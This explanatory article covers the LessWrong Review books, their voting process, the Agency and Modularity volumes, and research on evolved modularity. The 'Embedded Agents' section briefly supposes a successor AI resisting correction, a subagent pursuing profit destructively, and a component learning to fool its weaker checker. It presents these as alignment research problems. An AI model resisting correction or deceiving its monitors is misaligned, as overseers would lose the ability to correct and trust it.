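# The Agency and Modularity volumes of the LessWrong Review books

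## How the essays were chosen and sorted into books

LessWrong is a web forum about human rationality and artificial intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Users publish essays as posts, and readers vote on them. The running score of a post or user is called karma. In late 2019 the team that runs the site began the LessWrong Review, a yearly process in which users nominate, review and vote on posts from an earlier year. The first two Reviews each led to a set of printed books. *A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2020) has five small volumes of essays from 2018: *Epistemology*, *Agency*, *Coordination*, *Curiosity* and *Alignment*. *The Engines of Cognition* (2021) has four volumes of essays from 2019: *Trust*, *Modularity*, *Incentives* and *Failure*.

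The five essays in *Agency* are about how a person should act. The title can mislead because in AI research an agent is any system that chooses actions. Several of LessWrong's best-known writers work on agent foundations, research that seeks a mathematical account of what an agent is and how it reasons and decides, but *Agency* contains none of that work. "Embedded Agents" by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, an agent foundations essay, came first overall in the 2018 vote, and the editors printed it in *Alignment*, the volume on making the goals of AI systems match those of people. *Modularity*, a book about systems whose parts have simple interfaces, also contains theory of agents.

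### Nomination, review and vote

The first Review took about two months. It started with over 2,000 posts, according to Ben Pace (2020) in *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order*. A post needed two nominations to advance, and 75 posts got them. Users then had a month to write reviews. The organizers wanted criticism, and in *Please Critique Things for the Review!* they offered reviewers up to $2,000 in prize money, the same as the top authors. Thirty-nine users wrote 120 reviews.

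One organizer, writing in *Reviewing the Review* (2020), knew of at least four authors, two of them on the LessWrong team, who revised their posts in response. One of the revised posts, "Being a Robust Agent" by team member Raymond Arnold, appears in *Agency*. The site keeps the old version beside the new one.

Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote, which made 430 people eligible. Each voter first sorted posts into five buckets (No, Neutral, Good, Important, Crucial). The software turned the buckets into numerical weights, and the voter could then adjust the weights by hand. The scheme was quadratic voting, in which everyone has a fixed budget of points and each further unit of weight on the same item costs more than the last. The rule in *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* was "Your nth vote costs n points", with a budget of 500. A weight of n on one post therefore costs

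1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 points.

Suppose a voter gives one post 20 votes (210 points), a second 15 (120), a third 12 (78), a fourth 10 (55), a fifth 8 (36) and a sixth a single vote (1). That uses all 500 points for 66 votes. Voters can cast many more votes by spreading their points across more posts: three votes on each of the 75 posts use 450 points and total 225 votes. A voter who puts everything on a single post can cast at most 31 votes, which use 496 points.

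Negative votes used as many points as positive ones, and one voter came close to that limit, using 465 points (30 × 31/2) to give "Realism about Rationality" a weight of −30. A commenter wondered whether the software had inflated a casual "No" on an otherwise empty ballot. The vote must have been deliberate, since an organizer replied that the conversion had a cap and a lone "No" could never have gone below −6.

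Pace had proposed the scheme in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*. If every vote takes the same number of points, people put all their votes on their favourite. Requiring more points for each additional vote on a post makes them consider where the next point would do most good. A commenter explained this in economic terms. If V votes take about V²/2 points, the next vote takes about V, and a sensible voter stops when one more vote is worth only that many points. The number of votes then measures how much the voter values the post.

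A voting theorist who joined the discussion doubted the argument for quadratic voting. The argument assumes that individuals vote strategically, but the theorist said that strategic voting tends to appear where there are factions, and that quadratic voting resists factions no better than other methods do. The theorist put the chance that it was a bad idea at 50%, then tried to think of a better one and conceded that LessWrong, with its engaged voters and few factions, was close to the ideal case for quadratic voting.

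### How far to trust the ranking

Fifty-nine people voted, about one in seven of those eligible. Most posts drew between 10 and 20 voters, with a median of 17. The organizers explained in *2018 Review*, the January 2020 announcement of the results, that with so few voters, two or three people with moderately strong opinions could change a post's score by 10 to 15 points, enough to move it about ten places. They trusted the order to within about ten places and thought it very unlikely that the posts at the very top would have landed much lower. The first place of "Embedded Agents" is therefore solid, but a handful of voters could have decided whether an essay near the cut-off got into the book.

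The organizers also made two technical mistakes. First, for half of the voting period, the ballot listed posts from fewest nominations to most, and the first fifteen or so drew 15 to 30 percent more voters than the rest. Second, an error in the formula for charging points made the first negative vote on any post free. To correct for this, the team took one unit off the negative votes of the 18 users whom the error had let overspend, which moved a few posts by one place and even fewer by two or three. The team also threw out one ballot on which a user had spent 10,000 points.

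Under the faulty formula, a vote of −1 required no points, which made an existing loophole much wider. Only the differences between scores affect the ranking, so a voter could save points by lowering every weight by one without changing the ballot's effect. For example, a ballot of 50 posts with five at weight 10 and the rest at zero uses 275 points. Putting the five at 9 and the other 45 at −1 expresses the same preferences but uses 270 points, or only 225 with the faulty formula. Positive votes outnumbered negative ones by almost five to one, which suggests that few voters noticed in time. For the second Review, LessWrong added a button that re-centred a voter's weights.

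The vote added information that the karma scores didn't already contain. One commenter on the 2018 results found a correlation of 0.355 between vote scores and karma, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Without "Affordance Widths", a post that voters had pushed to −140 largely because of who wrote it, the correlation was 0.425. Squaring these figures shows that karma can account for between 13 and 18 percent of the variation in vote scores. That doesn't make the vote a measure of quality, though. In *Reviewing the Review*, one organizer felt that the vote had partly ranked posts by prestige, and gave "Affordance Widths" as the clearest case.

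One commenter asked more bluntly how so few voters could justify a book at all, unless each of them meant to buy fifty copies. Others answered that people who had not voted might still want to read it, and that a small print run is cheap. Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team has said the larger aim is to counter the internet's tendency to reward whatever is popular at the moment. The set of five volumes, each four inches by six, went on sale in December 2020 for $29. After more than 700 early sales, Pace and colleagues doubled the print run from 1,000 to 2,000. They soon passed 1,000 sold, although the team still expected to lose money on the printing. These sales showed that the commenter was wrong about demand, though they don't address the concern that 59 ballots is a small sample.

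For the second Review, the team widened the electorate. Under the rules in *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020), anyone who had registered before 2019 could nominate and vote, and a post needed at least one written review to reach the ballot. The organizers planned to give the votes of users with 1,000 or more karma about 70 percent of the weight in their decisions. Raymond Arnold and Oliver Habryka reported 88 voters and 116 posts in *2019 Review* (2021). Habryka estimated that participation grew by 30 to 80 percent, depending on the measure, and again saw little correlation with karma. Most of the new voters came from the wider electorate. Of the 88, 61 had 1,000 or more karma, two more than the 59 who had voted under the stricter rule a year before.

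### What the editors printed

Pace had first imagined a book of 25 to 30 posts. The finished set included 41 of the top 44 posts, plus some reviews, comments and a few extra pieces for context, so the five tables of contents list 44 essays. Pace said the editors cut the other three mainly for space. Larks's survey of the year's alignment research was nearly as long as one of the volumes and would have dated quickly. More than half of Katja Grace's "Will AI See Sudden Progress?" overlapped with a higher-ranked essay by Paul Christiano, and there was no room for Scott Alexander's "A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy".

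*The Engines of Cognition* followed a year later, in a larger format and at $30. In both years the team relied heavily on the vote but kept the right to make exceptions. The most conspicuous exception in the second set is "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled", also by Alexander, which came tenth and is the only top-fifteen essay missing from the listed contents. The organizers published no reason for the omission.

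The table lists the contents of the two volumes. A dash marks an essay missing from the organizers' lists of top results. The 2019 rankings are based on votes from users with 1,000 or more karma.

| Volume | Author | Essay | Place in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agency* | Michael "Valentine" Smith | Noticing the Taste of Lotus | – |
| | Scott Alexander | The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life | 8 |
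| | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Meta-Honesty: Firming up Honesty Around its Edge-Cases | – |
| | Kaj Sotala | Explaining Insight Meditation and Enlightenment in Non-Mysterious Terms | – |
| | Raymond Arnold | Being a Robust Agent | – |
| *Modularity* | John Wentworth | Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits | – |
| | Rohin Shah | Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence | – |
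| | Kaj Sotala | Building up to an Internal Family Systems model | – |
| | John Wentworth | Being the (Pareto) Best in the World | 5 |
| | Raymond Arnold | The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag" | 13 |
| | Elizabeth Van Nostrand | Literature Review: Distributed Teams | – |
| | John Wentworth | Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments | – |
| | John Wentworth | Evolution of Modularity | – |
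| | Raymond Arnold | You Have About Five Words | 12 |
| | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities | – |
| | Abram Demski | Alignment Research Field Guide | – |
| | Wei Dai | Forum participation as a research strategy | – |
| | Abram Demski | The Credit Assignment Problem | – |
| | Abram Demski | Selection vs Control | 11 |

*Agency* is the thinnest of the first five books. *Epistemology*, *Coordination* and *Alignment* have ten essays each and *Curiosity* has nine.

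### Where the theory of agents went

The editors spread the agent-foundations writers' essays across both sets. In the first set, *Alignment* contains "Embedded Agents", Garrabrant's "Robustness to Scale" (tied for fifteenth in the vote) and Shah's "Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal-Directed Behavior". Demski's "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", which placed sixth, is in *Epistemology*. Two more of Demski's essays are in *Curiosity*. One of them, on the "untrollable mathematician", was the only post on the 2018 ballot that nobody voted against.

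In the second set, *Incentives* contains both of Garrabrant's pieces, "Yes Requires the Possibility of No" and the jointly written "Risks from Learned Optimization". Demski appears in *Incentives*, *Failure* and *Modularity*. John Wentworth has two essays in *Trust* and four in *Modularity*.

The essays are in print because of the vote, but the editors sorted them by theme. They came closest to giving a reason for the sorting in their short introductions to the volumes on LessWrong. There they define agency as "the ability to take action in the world and control the future", which would cover a machine as well as a person. They then describe people as having no single simple goal and living with "a weird amalgam of desires and wants". All five essays fit that second description. In the introduction to *Alignment*, the editors write that the laws of reasoning and decision-making apply similarly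 to human and artificial agents, and that much of LessWrong's insight into rationality came from work on AI. On that view, an essay about agents in general belongs with alignment. Pace added that the *Alignment* volume opens with AI progress and risk, to motivate a newcomer, before it reaches the open research questions.

For a time it was unclear whether alignment posts belonged in the Review. During the 2018 nominations, Pace added a note to *Good posts you might want to nominate in the 2018 Review* saying that alignment posts with no bearing on human rationality did not need to go through this process, and that the team would probably find another way to review them and make them into books. In *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, Pace wrote that many users could not tell good alignment posts from bad ones, and hoped to see a separate book of the Embedded Agency series, which includes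 "Embedded Agents". Pace still expected some alignment posts to get through because of their value to general readers, and some did. Of the 75 posts on the ballot, 20 were about AI, and two of those placed first and second.

After the vote, the organizers raised the idea of a separate Alignment Review, but the second set of books has no volume on alignment, so essays on AI and on the theory of agents had to go under one of four general themes. The introduction to *Modularity* on LessWrong describes structures whose parts have simple interfaces, so that people can inspect, repair and reuse them. That description clearly fits Wentworth's essays on biology and evolution. It fits Yudkowsky on consistent preferences and Demski on selection and control less closely, and the editors published no reason for putting them there.

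## Agency as a personal skill, and the theory of agents printed elsewhere in the set

The editors of *Agency* define agency partly as control over the future. They also think people have a mixture of desires rather than a single goal, so anyone who hopes to control the future first has to work out what they want. The editors add that people would like to be honest and brave, but that it is unclear how such virtues can rest on "the cold-seeming math of decision-making".

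### Consistent policies

In *Being a Robust Agent* (2018), Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, advises people to replace some of their impulses with policies they have thought through. Arnold concedes that instinct and common advice may work better in familiar settings with clear rules. But they tend to fail when the environment changes, when a plan is too unusual for common wisdom to cover, or when people need to cooperate and have no reliable way to do it.

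The rewritten version of *Being a Robust Agent* describes four components of robust agency: choosing deliberately what to aim for, understanding one's own motives in detail, resolving contradictory preferences, and allowing for other people's goals and strategies. For example, someone may want both to make long-term plans and to be free to drop them at any time, which will annoy friends who joined the plans. A person whose preferences are at least predictable can make deals with others and with their own future self.

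One of Arnold's examples comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices, offers two boxes, one of which holds $1,000. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the other only if it predicted that the person would leave the $1,000 behind. Arnold advises being someone who would clearly leave it, even if Omega is right only 90 percent of the time. At that accuracy, people who leave it gain $900,000 on average (0.9 × $1,000,000), and people who take both gain $101,000 (0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000). Many philosophers would still take both, because Omega has already filled the boxes and the choice can't change what is in them. Arnold's everyday version, being someone whom friends can see is safe to trust with a secret, avoids that dispute.

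Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the people who inspired the essay, reviewed the first version and liked the advice but thought the essay didn't explain why it mattered. Arnold then added a section on the reasons and spelled out the four components. He briefly changed the title to "Being a Robust, Coherent Agent" but decided it was worse. Oliver Habryka had objected to a line against getting upset with people who have no incentive to cooperate, arguing that anger often creates that incentive. The new version acknowledges that anger sometimes works. Arnold's complaint was about people who repeatedly get angry without checking whether it helps.

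Matt Goldenberg disputes a more basic claim of Arnold's, that each small gain in consistency or self-understanding should make life a little better. Goldenberg says he often has to give up some consistency to get better results, because the brain's efficient habits can directly oppose textbook rationality. Arnold concedes that rebuilding one's decision-making can make things worse at first and that some people have hurt themselves trying, and so recommends having a job, savings and friends first. Both offer only experience as evidence. About two years after the Review, Arnold reported that the essay had been useful with close collaborators, but had no strong sense that it had helped anyone else.

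### Noticing wants and thoughts

Michael "Valentine" Smith's "Noticing the Taste of Lotus" is about losing sight of a goal while apparently still pursuing it. Smith returned to Duolingo, a language-learning app, to practise French and found that the company had added achievements. Smith earned a star for about five lessons without mistakes, saw that twenty flawless lessons in a row would earn a second, and immediately wanted it. Repeating early lessons and looking up doubtful words would have been an easy way to get it, but wouldn't have helped Smith hold a conversation. In the *Odyssey*, people who eat the lotus stop caring about anything except more lotus. Smith claims that people can learn to recognize how this kind of want feels, and that they should be especially careful when someone else designed the thing they want, because the designer's incentives probably differ from theirs. Smith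 doesn't tell anyone to give up games. People who allow themselves to play don't need to invent excuses, and can look honestly at what the game does to them.

The essay suggests that a person's real goals are good and that the distraction comes from outside. This did not match one commenter's experience. Their worst impulses, such as contacting former partners to annoy them, were their own, and Facebook only made them easier to act on. Another commenter ignored Duolingo's other rewards but cared about keeping a daily streak, and after a year had got further than most acquaintances. Looking back, Smith regretted the alarm about hijacked minds and noted that people differ a great deal. Smith's mother, for example, was a keen Duolingo user but cared nothing for the achievements. Smith still thought the feeling was worth learning to notice. It can alert people that what they want may no longer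 match their goal, but they still have to decide which to follow.

Kaj Sotala's essay also depends on noticing. Smith had written posts about "Looking", a skill of observing one's own mind, and Sotala was annoyed by the suggestion that nobody could explain it from the outside. *My attempt to explain Looking, insight meditation, and enlightenment in non-mysterious terms* (2018) begins with cognitive fusion, a term from psychotherapy. A person who is fused with a thought experiences it as a fact about the world. Defusion means stepping back from the thought, for instance by changing "I am a terrible person" to "I'm having the thought that I am a terrible person". Fusion is useful when stopping to examine a fear would be dangerous, such as when a car is speeding towards someone.

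Sotala describes many kinds of meditation as practice in defusion. The meditator attends to the breath until a distraction arises, such as the thought that something else is more important. Arguing with the thought means accepting its terms, so the meditator drops it and returns to the breath. With practice, people begin to notice earlier steps in their own thinking. While listening to a recorded woodblock, Sotala noticed a faint mental picture of one object striking another. The picture changed from session to session, from a hammer in a dwarven mine to drops of water on a phone, so Sotala's mind must have been making it up. Another time, Sotala traced the thought "I can't be happy" to a mental image of a happy person as a cheerful, outgoing girl, and seeing that this image was too narrow solved the problem. Sotala describes Looking as the ability to notice such intermediate steps.

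Sotala then argues that pain turns into suffering when the mind flinches away from it to protect a self. Close enough observation reveals this self to be a story the mind tells. Someone who sees this would still feel fear and anger but no longer mind them.

A reviewer praised the explanation but pointed out that Sotala gives no support for several claims, including the claim that meditation reveals what causes a person's thoughts. Sotala's examples illustrate the problem, because an image that comes before a thought need not have caused it. The claims about enlightenment are also hard to check, since Sotala expects little visible change and quotes a paper in which even those closest to people in advanced meditative states mostly noticed none. Sotala admits to not having reached full enlightenment and to being least sure about its long-term nature. The simple defusion exercises don't depend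 on these claims.

### Where definitions of happiness and morality part

Arnold's advice assumes that people can make their goals consistent. Scott Alexander (2018) gives a reason to doubt this in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. He starts from a statistical fact that the LessWrong user Thrasymachus had explained earlier: even when two traits are strongly correlated, the person who ranks first in one rarely ranks first in the other.

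Suppose that 1,000 people take a reading test and a writing test, that the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. The best reader will on average score about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in reading. To get that person's expected writing score, multiply by the correlation:

0.8 × 3.24 ≈ 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

The best writer's expected score is also about 3.24, and a score of 2.6 would rank roughly fifth in writing. Actual writing scores vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so the best reader will sometimes come first in both.

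Alexander thinks happiness works in a similar way. Scandinavian countries score highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. People learn the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't show which part of happiness matters most. Two people could therefore agree on nearly every question about happiness and still disagree on whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

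The same goes for morality, where charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong under every major system. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, might require filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality might require everyone to sing hymns forever. Alexander compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. People learned their moral sense from cases where the systems agree, so the extremes of both repel them.

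The statistics support only part of this argument. In the example above, the best reader is still a superb writer, but a religious believer would regard the universe of drugged rats as an abomination. Alexander admits that correlated scores may therefore be the wrong metaphor. The essay's stronger argument is that someone learning from a handful of easy examples could arrive at many different rules that give different answers in cases nobody has met. That argument would hold even if the rules were not correlated at all outside the familiar cases.

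In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Guzey disputes the step about happiness in Alexander's argument, claiming that meaning comes from struggling against adversity, so people can gain it only by giving up positive emotion, and the two are perfectly negatively correlated. This is too strong, because it implies that no life could be both more pleasant and more meaningful than another, and the life of Alexander's millionaire is surely both compared with the prisoner's. A weaker negative correlation is possible, and would make "happiness" a less natural category than "strength".

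To avoid choosing among the moral systems, one commenter suggested scaling them so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, then picking the action whose lowest rating from any system is highest. This rules out both the rats and the hymns, but someone still has to decide which systems to include.

### Honesty about when one would lie

In *Meta-Honesty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) tries to find a rule of honesty that people could keep without exception. He had long followed the rule of never saying anything literally false, which the essay calls the wizard's code, after a novel by Ursula Le Guin. One problem with the code is that it favours people who are quick with words, since even "How are you?" can require a truthful but polite answer. Another is that Yudkowsky would break it by lying to the Gestapo about Jews in the attic.

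Refusing to answer doesn't solve the second problem. Saying "I can neither confirm nor deny that" gives nothing away only if the speaker also says it when there is nothing to hide, which would mean never giving a straight answer to questions like "What were you doing last night?" Even then, the Gestapo would search the house of anyone who refused to answer.

Under Yudkowsky's replacement, a person must be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and must never lie when someone sincerely asks them, under this code, when they would lie. Yudkowsky stresses that this doesn't make lying acceptable, and that a person should tell only lies they would publicly defend as right for an unusually honest person to tell.

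Under the code, a householder who is hiding refugees may lie to an officer who asks whether anyone is in the attic. But an officer who knows the code might ask, "Would you lie about having Jews in your attic?" A truthful yes would raise suspicion, and a false no would break the code's one absolute rule. Yudkowsky's solution is for everyone, loyal or not, to decline any hypothetical question that might expose a real secret, so that declining reveals nothing. In an imagined dialogue, Yudkowsky plays the householder and talks instead about hiding Hitler from assassins. The officer still orders a search, but says that a sworn denial would have brought twice as many men.

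The code therefore does little for the refugees in the dialogue. Yudkowsky accepts this, because an officer who knows the code will almost certainly never appear and a rule that people can fully trust is worth the tiny risk. But the solution also works only if loyal citizens decline such questions, and they won't unless they know the code too.

Yudkowsky also worries that people tend to ignore a rule once they hear it has exceptions, and that many might simplify this one to "lying is fine if I would admit it". Zack M. Davis replied in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019) that words can mean so many things in context that it is often unclear what counts as literally false. This is a bigger problem for the wizard's code than for its replacement, because the second part of Yudkowsky's rule also covers questions about when a person would mislead.

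### Agents inside their world

Arnold offers another test of a good policy, which is whether AI engineers who saw a person's decision-making on a whiteboard would choose to build it. In the comments, Arnold doubted that personal agency needs a neat mathematical theory. A little more consistency can reduce wasted effort without one. Arnold had expected such a theory to matter more for AI, because people will scale up an AI's mind much further than their own.

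The theory of agents is in *Alignment*, whose editors tell newcomers to read its essays as letters between scientists in an unfamiliar field. "Embedded Agents", which came first in the 2018 vote, introduces a longer illustrated series. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper version, *Embedded Agency* (2019), contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and she has to reason about her own choices as part of it.

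Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of agents like Alexei. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, so AIXI doesn't fit inside any of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear account of Emmy, and divide the difficulties into four overlapping problems.

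**Decision theory.** Emmy has to ask what would happen if she took an action that she may be able to prove she won't take. "Embedded Agency" gives the example of an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If the agent knows it won't take the $10, the probability of that action is zero, and the usual formula for the action's expected result divides zero by zero. An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this earns more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "taking the $5 earns $5, and taking the $10 earns $0".

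1. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The first half is correct, and the second half holds because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P.

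Given enough time, the agent therefore proves P and takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake.

**Embedded world-models.** Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and rules some out as evidence comes in. Emmy's head is too small to hold even one complete and accurate description of her world, so the true one isn't on her list. Her goals may also refer to things that don't exist. A commenter on Alexander's essay quoted Wei Dai's example of a robot that sees the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and has the goal of reducing the number of blue ones. The real world has no such cells, so it is unclear what would meet that goal.

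**Robust delegation** concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. The first agent decides what to build, but the successor can outwit it afterwards. For example, the first agent may want to be able to correct the successor later, but the successor has a reason to resist, since a correction could stop it from reaching its current goals.

Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the agent's own goals. An agent that wants to save the world may create a part whose only job is to make money, and that part could propose a plan that looks like ordinary business but destroys the world for a larger profit. Such parts can also appear by accident, when an agent searches through so many possible solutions that some of them are agents themselves.

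Garrabrant's short essay "Robustness to Scale", also in *Alignment*, offers a related test for AI designs. A design should stay safe, or at least fail gently, if the system turns out to be much more or much less capable than its designers expected. It should also cope when one part becomes more capable than another. For instance, a part may learn to fool a weaker part that is supposed to check it. Demski and Garrabrant return to this condition in their discussion of subsystem alignment.

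Reviewers valued *Embedded Agents* mainly for its questions. One called it the friendliest explanation of MIRI's research agenda then available, and wanted it in the book if alignment posts were eligible at all. Another said it was the first writing on AI alignment they had read that seemed to focus on the right questions. An agent foundations researcher thought it didn't quite convey their own approach, but didn't know how to do better. The first release came in 2018 and the paper in early 2019, and Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated every version in August 2020. The text is a survey of obstacles, and that update was six years old by 2026, so its lists of open problems are a poor guide to what remains unsolved.

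### Does *Agency* have a theme?

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, reviewed all five books. In *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2022), he quotes the editors' definition of agency and concludes that the volume "does not have a coherent theme", though he finds several of its essays very interesting. He is right by that definition, since Alexander's essay is about what words mean and Sotala's is largely about feeling less need to control one's experience.

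The editors' remarks about mixed desires fit the volume much better. Arnold wants to put those desires in order, Smith and Sotala want to observe them, and Alexander doubts that they add up to one consistent goal. Yudkowsky's essay fits the editors' question about grounding honesty in the mathematics of decisions. Gasarch describes the essays by Yudkowsky, Smith and Alexander but says only that the others (Arnold's and Sotala's) were "of the same type", although Arnold's addresses the editors' puzzle most directly.

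"Embedded Agents" would also have suited this theme. In both Emmy's money-making part and Smith's pursuit of stars, a smaller goal replaces the one it was supposed to serve. The resemblance is loose, because Smith's advice comes from watching one person's reactions to an app and uses no theory of agents.

Gasarch adds that the essays make interesting points but don't really answer the hard questions they take on. Gasarch doesn't hold this against them, and compares them to philosophy, where an attempt at an answer is interesting in itself. The disagreement between Arnold and Alexander is a good example. Arnold recommends resolving contradictions among one's preferences, while Alexander argues that any moral rule, followed far enough, leads to something most people would reject. Neither essay explains how far a person should go.

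## Modularity: why systems divide into parts with simple interfaces

*Modularity* has a clearer theme than *Agency*. It is about systems, designed or evolved, whose parts have simple interfaces. Such parts are easy to inspect, repair and reuse, but the editors also point out that when a part's boundary is much simpler than its inside, most of the information inside never gets out, and the parts may fail to coordinate.

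To measure modularity, researchers often draw a system as a network of nodes and links and ask whether the links cluster more than chance would predict. For a given division of the nodes into modules, the score is

Q = Σ [L_s/L − (d_s/2L)²],

where the sum runs over the modules s. L is the number of links in the network, L_s is the number inside module s, and d_s is the number of link ends at that module's nodes. L_s/L is the share of all links that fall inside the module, and (d_s/2L)² is the share that would fall there if link ends paired up at random.

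A network of two triangles joined by a single link has 7 links and so 14 link ends. Each triangle has 3 links inside it and 7 link ends, and contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.18, so Q is about 0.36. Treating all six nodes as one module would give a Q of 1 − 1 = 0. Researchers usually report the highest Q they can find for any division. Q doesn't depend on what the links carry, so two links between modules lower the score even if their effects always cancel out.

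### Order in living cells

John Wentworth's *Book Review* (2019) explains how a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, *An Introduction to Systems Biology: Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, helped change his mind about whether living things are opaque to humans. He used to agree with another biologist, who thought they were. That biologist had used simulated evolution to produce an electronic circuit and asked an electrical engineer to work out what it did. The engineer refused, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans", and the biologist thought living things were opaque for the same reason.

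Alon's main evidence comes from the bacterium *E. coli*. Proteins called transcription factors switch its genes on and off, including the genes for other transcription factors. Mutations can easily connect any factor to any gene, but the resulting network isn't random. It has 424 nodes and 519 connections, and 40 of its factors regulate themselves, compared with about 1.2 in a random network of the same size. It also has 42 feed-forward loops, in which one factor regulates a second and both regulate a third gene, compared with about 1.7 in a random network. Two of the eight possible types of feed-forward loop account for 80 percent of those in the bacterium.

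Other designs look wasteful until one knows what they are for. A cell senses a chemical outside it through receptors on its surface, but the number of receptors varies by chance. With 20 percent more receptors, a simple detector would register a signal 20 percent too strong. In many cells the receptor both activates and deactivates the same internal signal molecule, which seems pointless. Suppose there are R receptors, A active molecules and I inactive ones, and that a and b are the rates of activation and deactivation per receptor. The two processes balance when

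a × R × I = b × R × A, so A/I = a/b.

R has dropped out, but the ratio still carries the signal because the rates a and b depend on how much of the outside chemical has bound to the receptors. This is an example of a simple interface because the rest of the cell can respond to the chemical without correcting for the number of receptors.

One commenter suspected a strong selection effect in the book's examples, because biologists are most likely to work out and teach the mechanisms that people can understand. The doubt is reasonable for cases like the receptor, but the *E. coli* counts cover a whole network. Another commenter found the conclusion trivial, since a clever person can understand almost any mechanism with enough effort. Wentworth replied that the same few designs keep recurring, which makes biology much easier to learn than a collection of unrelated mechanisms would be, even if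 each were understandable.

### Changing goals or costly connections

The review shows that cells contain recognizable structure but doesn't explain why evolution produces it. In simulations, evolution usually doesn't produce such structure. *Evolution of Modularity* (Wentworth, 2019) takes an explanation from the last chapter of Alon's book. That explanation rests on an experiment by Alon and Nadav Kashtan.

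Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, evolved logic circuits and small neural networks on a computer. In one task, a neural network received an image four pixels wide and two high, and had to check for one kind of pattern on the left and another on the right. When the goal stayed fixed, evolution produced tangled networks. In the other condition, the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", which require recognizing the same patterns and differ only in how the results are combined. These networks evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs, and only this final part had to change at each switch. The logic circuits, whose goal changed every 20 generations, also became modular, and they reached a given level of performance faster than circuits with a fixed goal.

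Wentworth sums up the idea as "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". Different bacteria pursue different chemicals and have different amounts of energy for doing so, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. An animal's food can change while the air stays the same, and animals have separate guts and lungs. The ribosome, which builds proteins, has had nearly the same job throughout its evolution, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Wentworth says he has seen no quantitative evidence that natural environments change in this way. Follow-up studies to the 2005 experiment did find some support in bacteria, whose metabolic networks tend to be more modular when their environments change more often.

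Alon's group also studied how the effect might work. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) found a version simple enough to solve with equations that also evolved modules quickly when goals varied. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals lead to modular networks if mutations multiply the strength of a connection by a random number, but not if they add a random number instead. Multiplication leaves a connection near zero still near zero, so weak links tend to disappear.

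In 2022 a team that Wentworth mentored tried to repeat the neural-network experiment but got tangled networks under both fixed and changing goals, at every mutation rate and population size they tried. They had simplified the method for choosing parents and had not yet tried the logic circuits, so the failure isn't conclusive. They suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favors networks that are good at that one switch, and proposed never showing a network the same goal twice. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated gene networks that never became more modular under alternating targets, even when only half of the target changed.

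The main rival explanation is that modularity arises from pressure to limit connections, because nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested this in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), using the same eight-pixel task with a goal that stayed fixed for 25,000 generations. Half of the 100 runs selected networks for performance alone. The other half also favoured networks with shorter connections, though this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

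| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |

To help explain the result, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each level of connection penalty and modularity. Perfect networks existed at every level of modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favor modules, but the perfect networks with the lowest penalties were all highly modular. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also produced modular networks. Changing goals did too, and combining them with a connection penalty gave the highest scores, so the two explanations are compatible. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015)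 later found that penalizing connections also leads to modules within modules.

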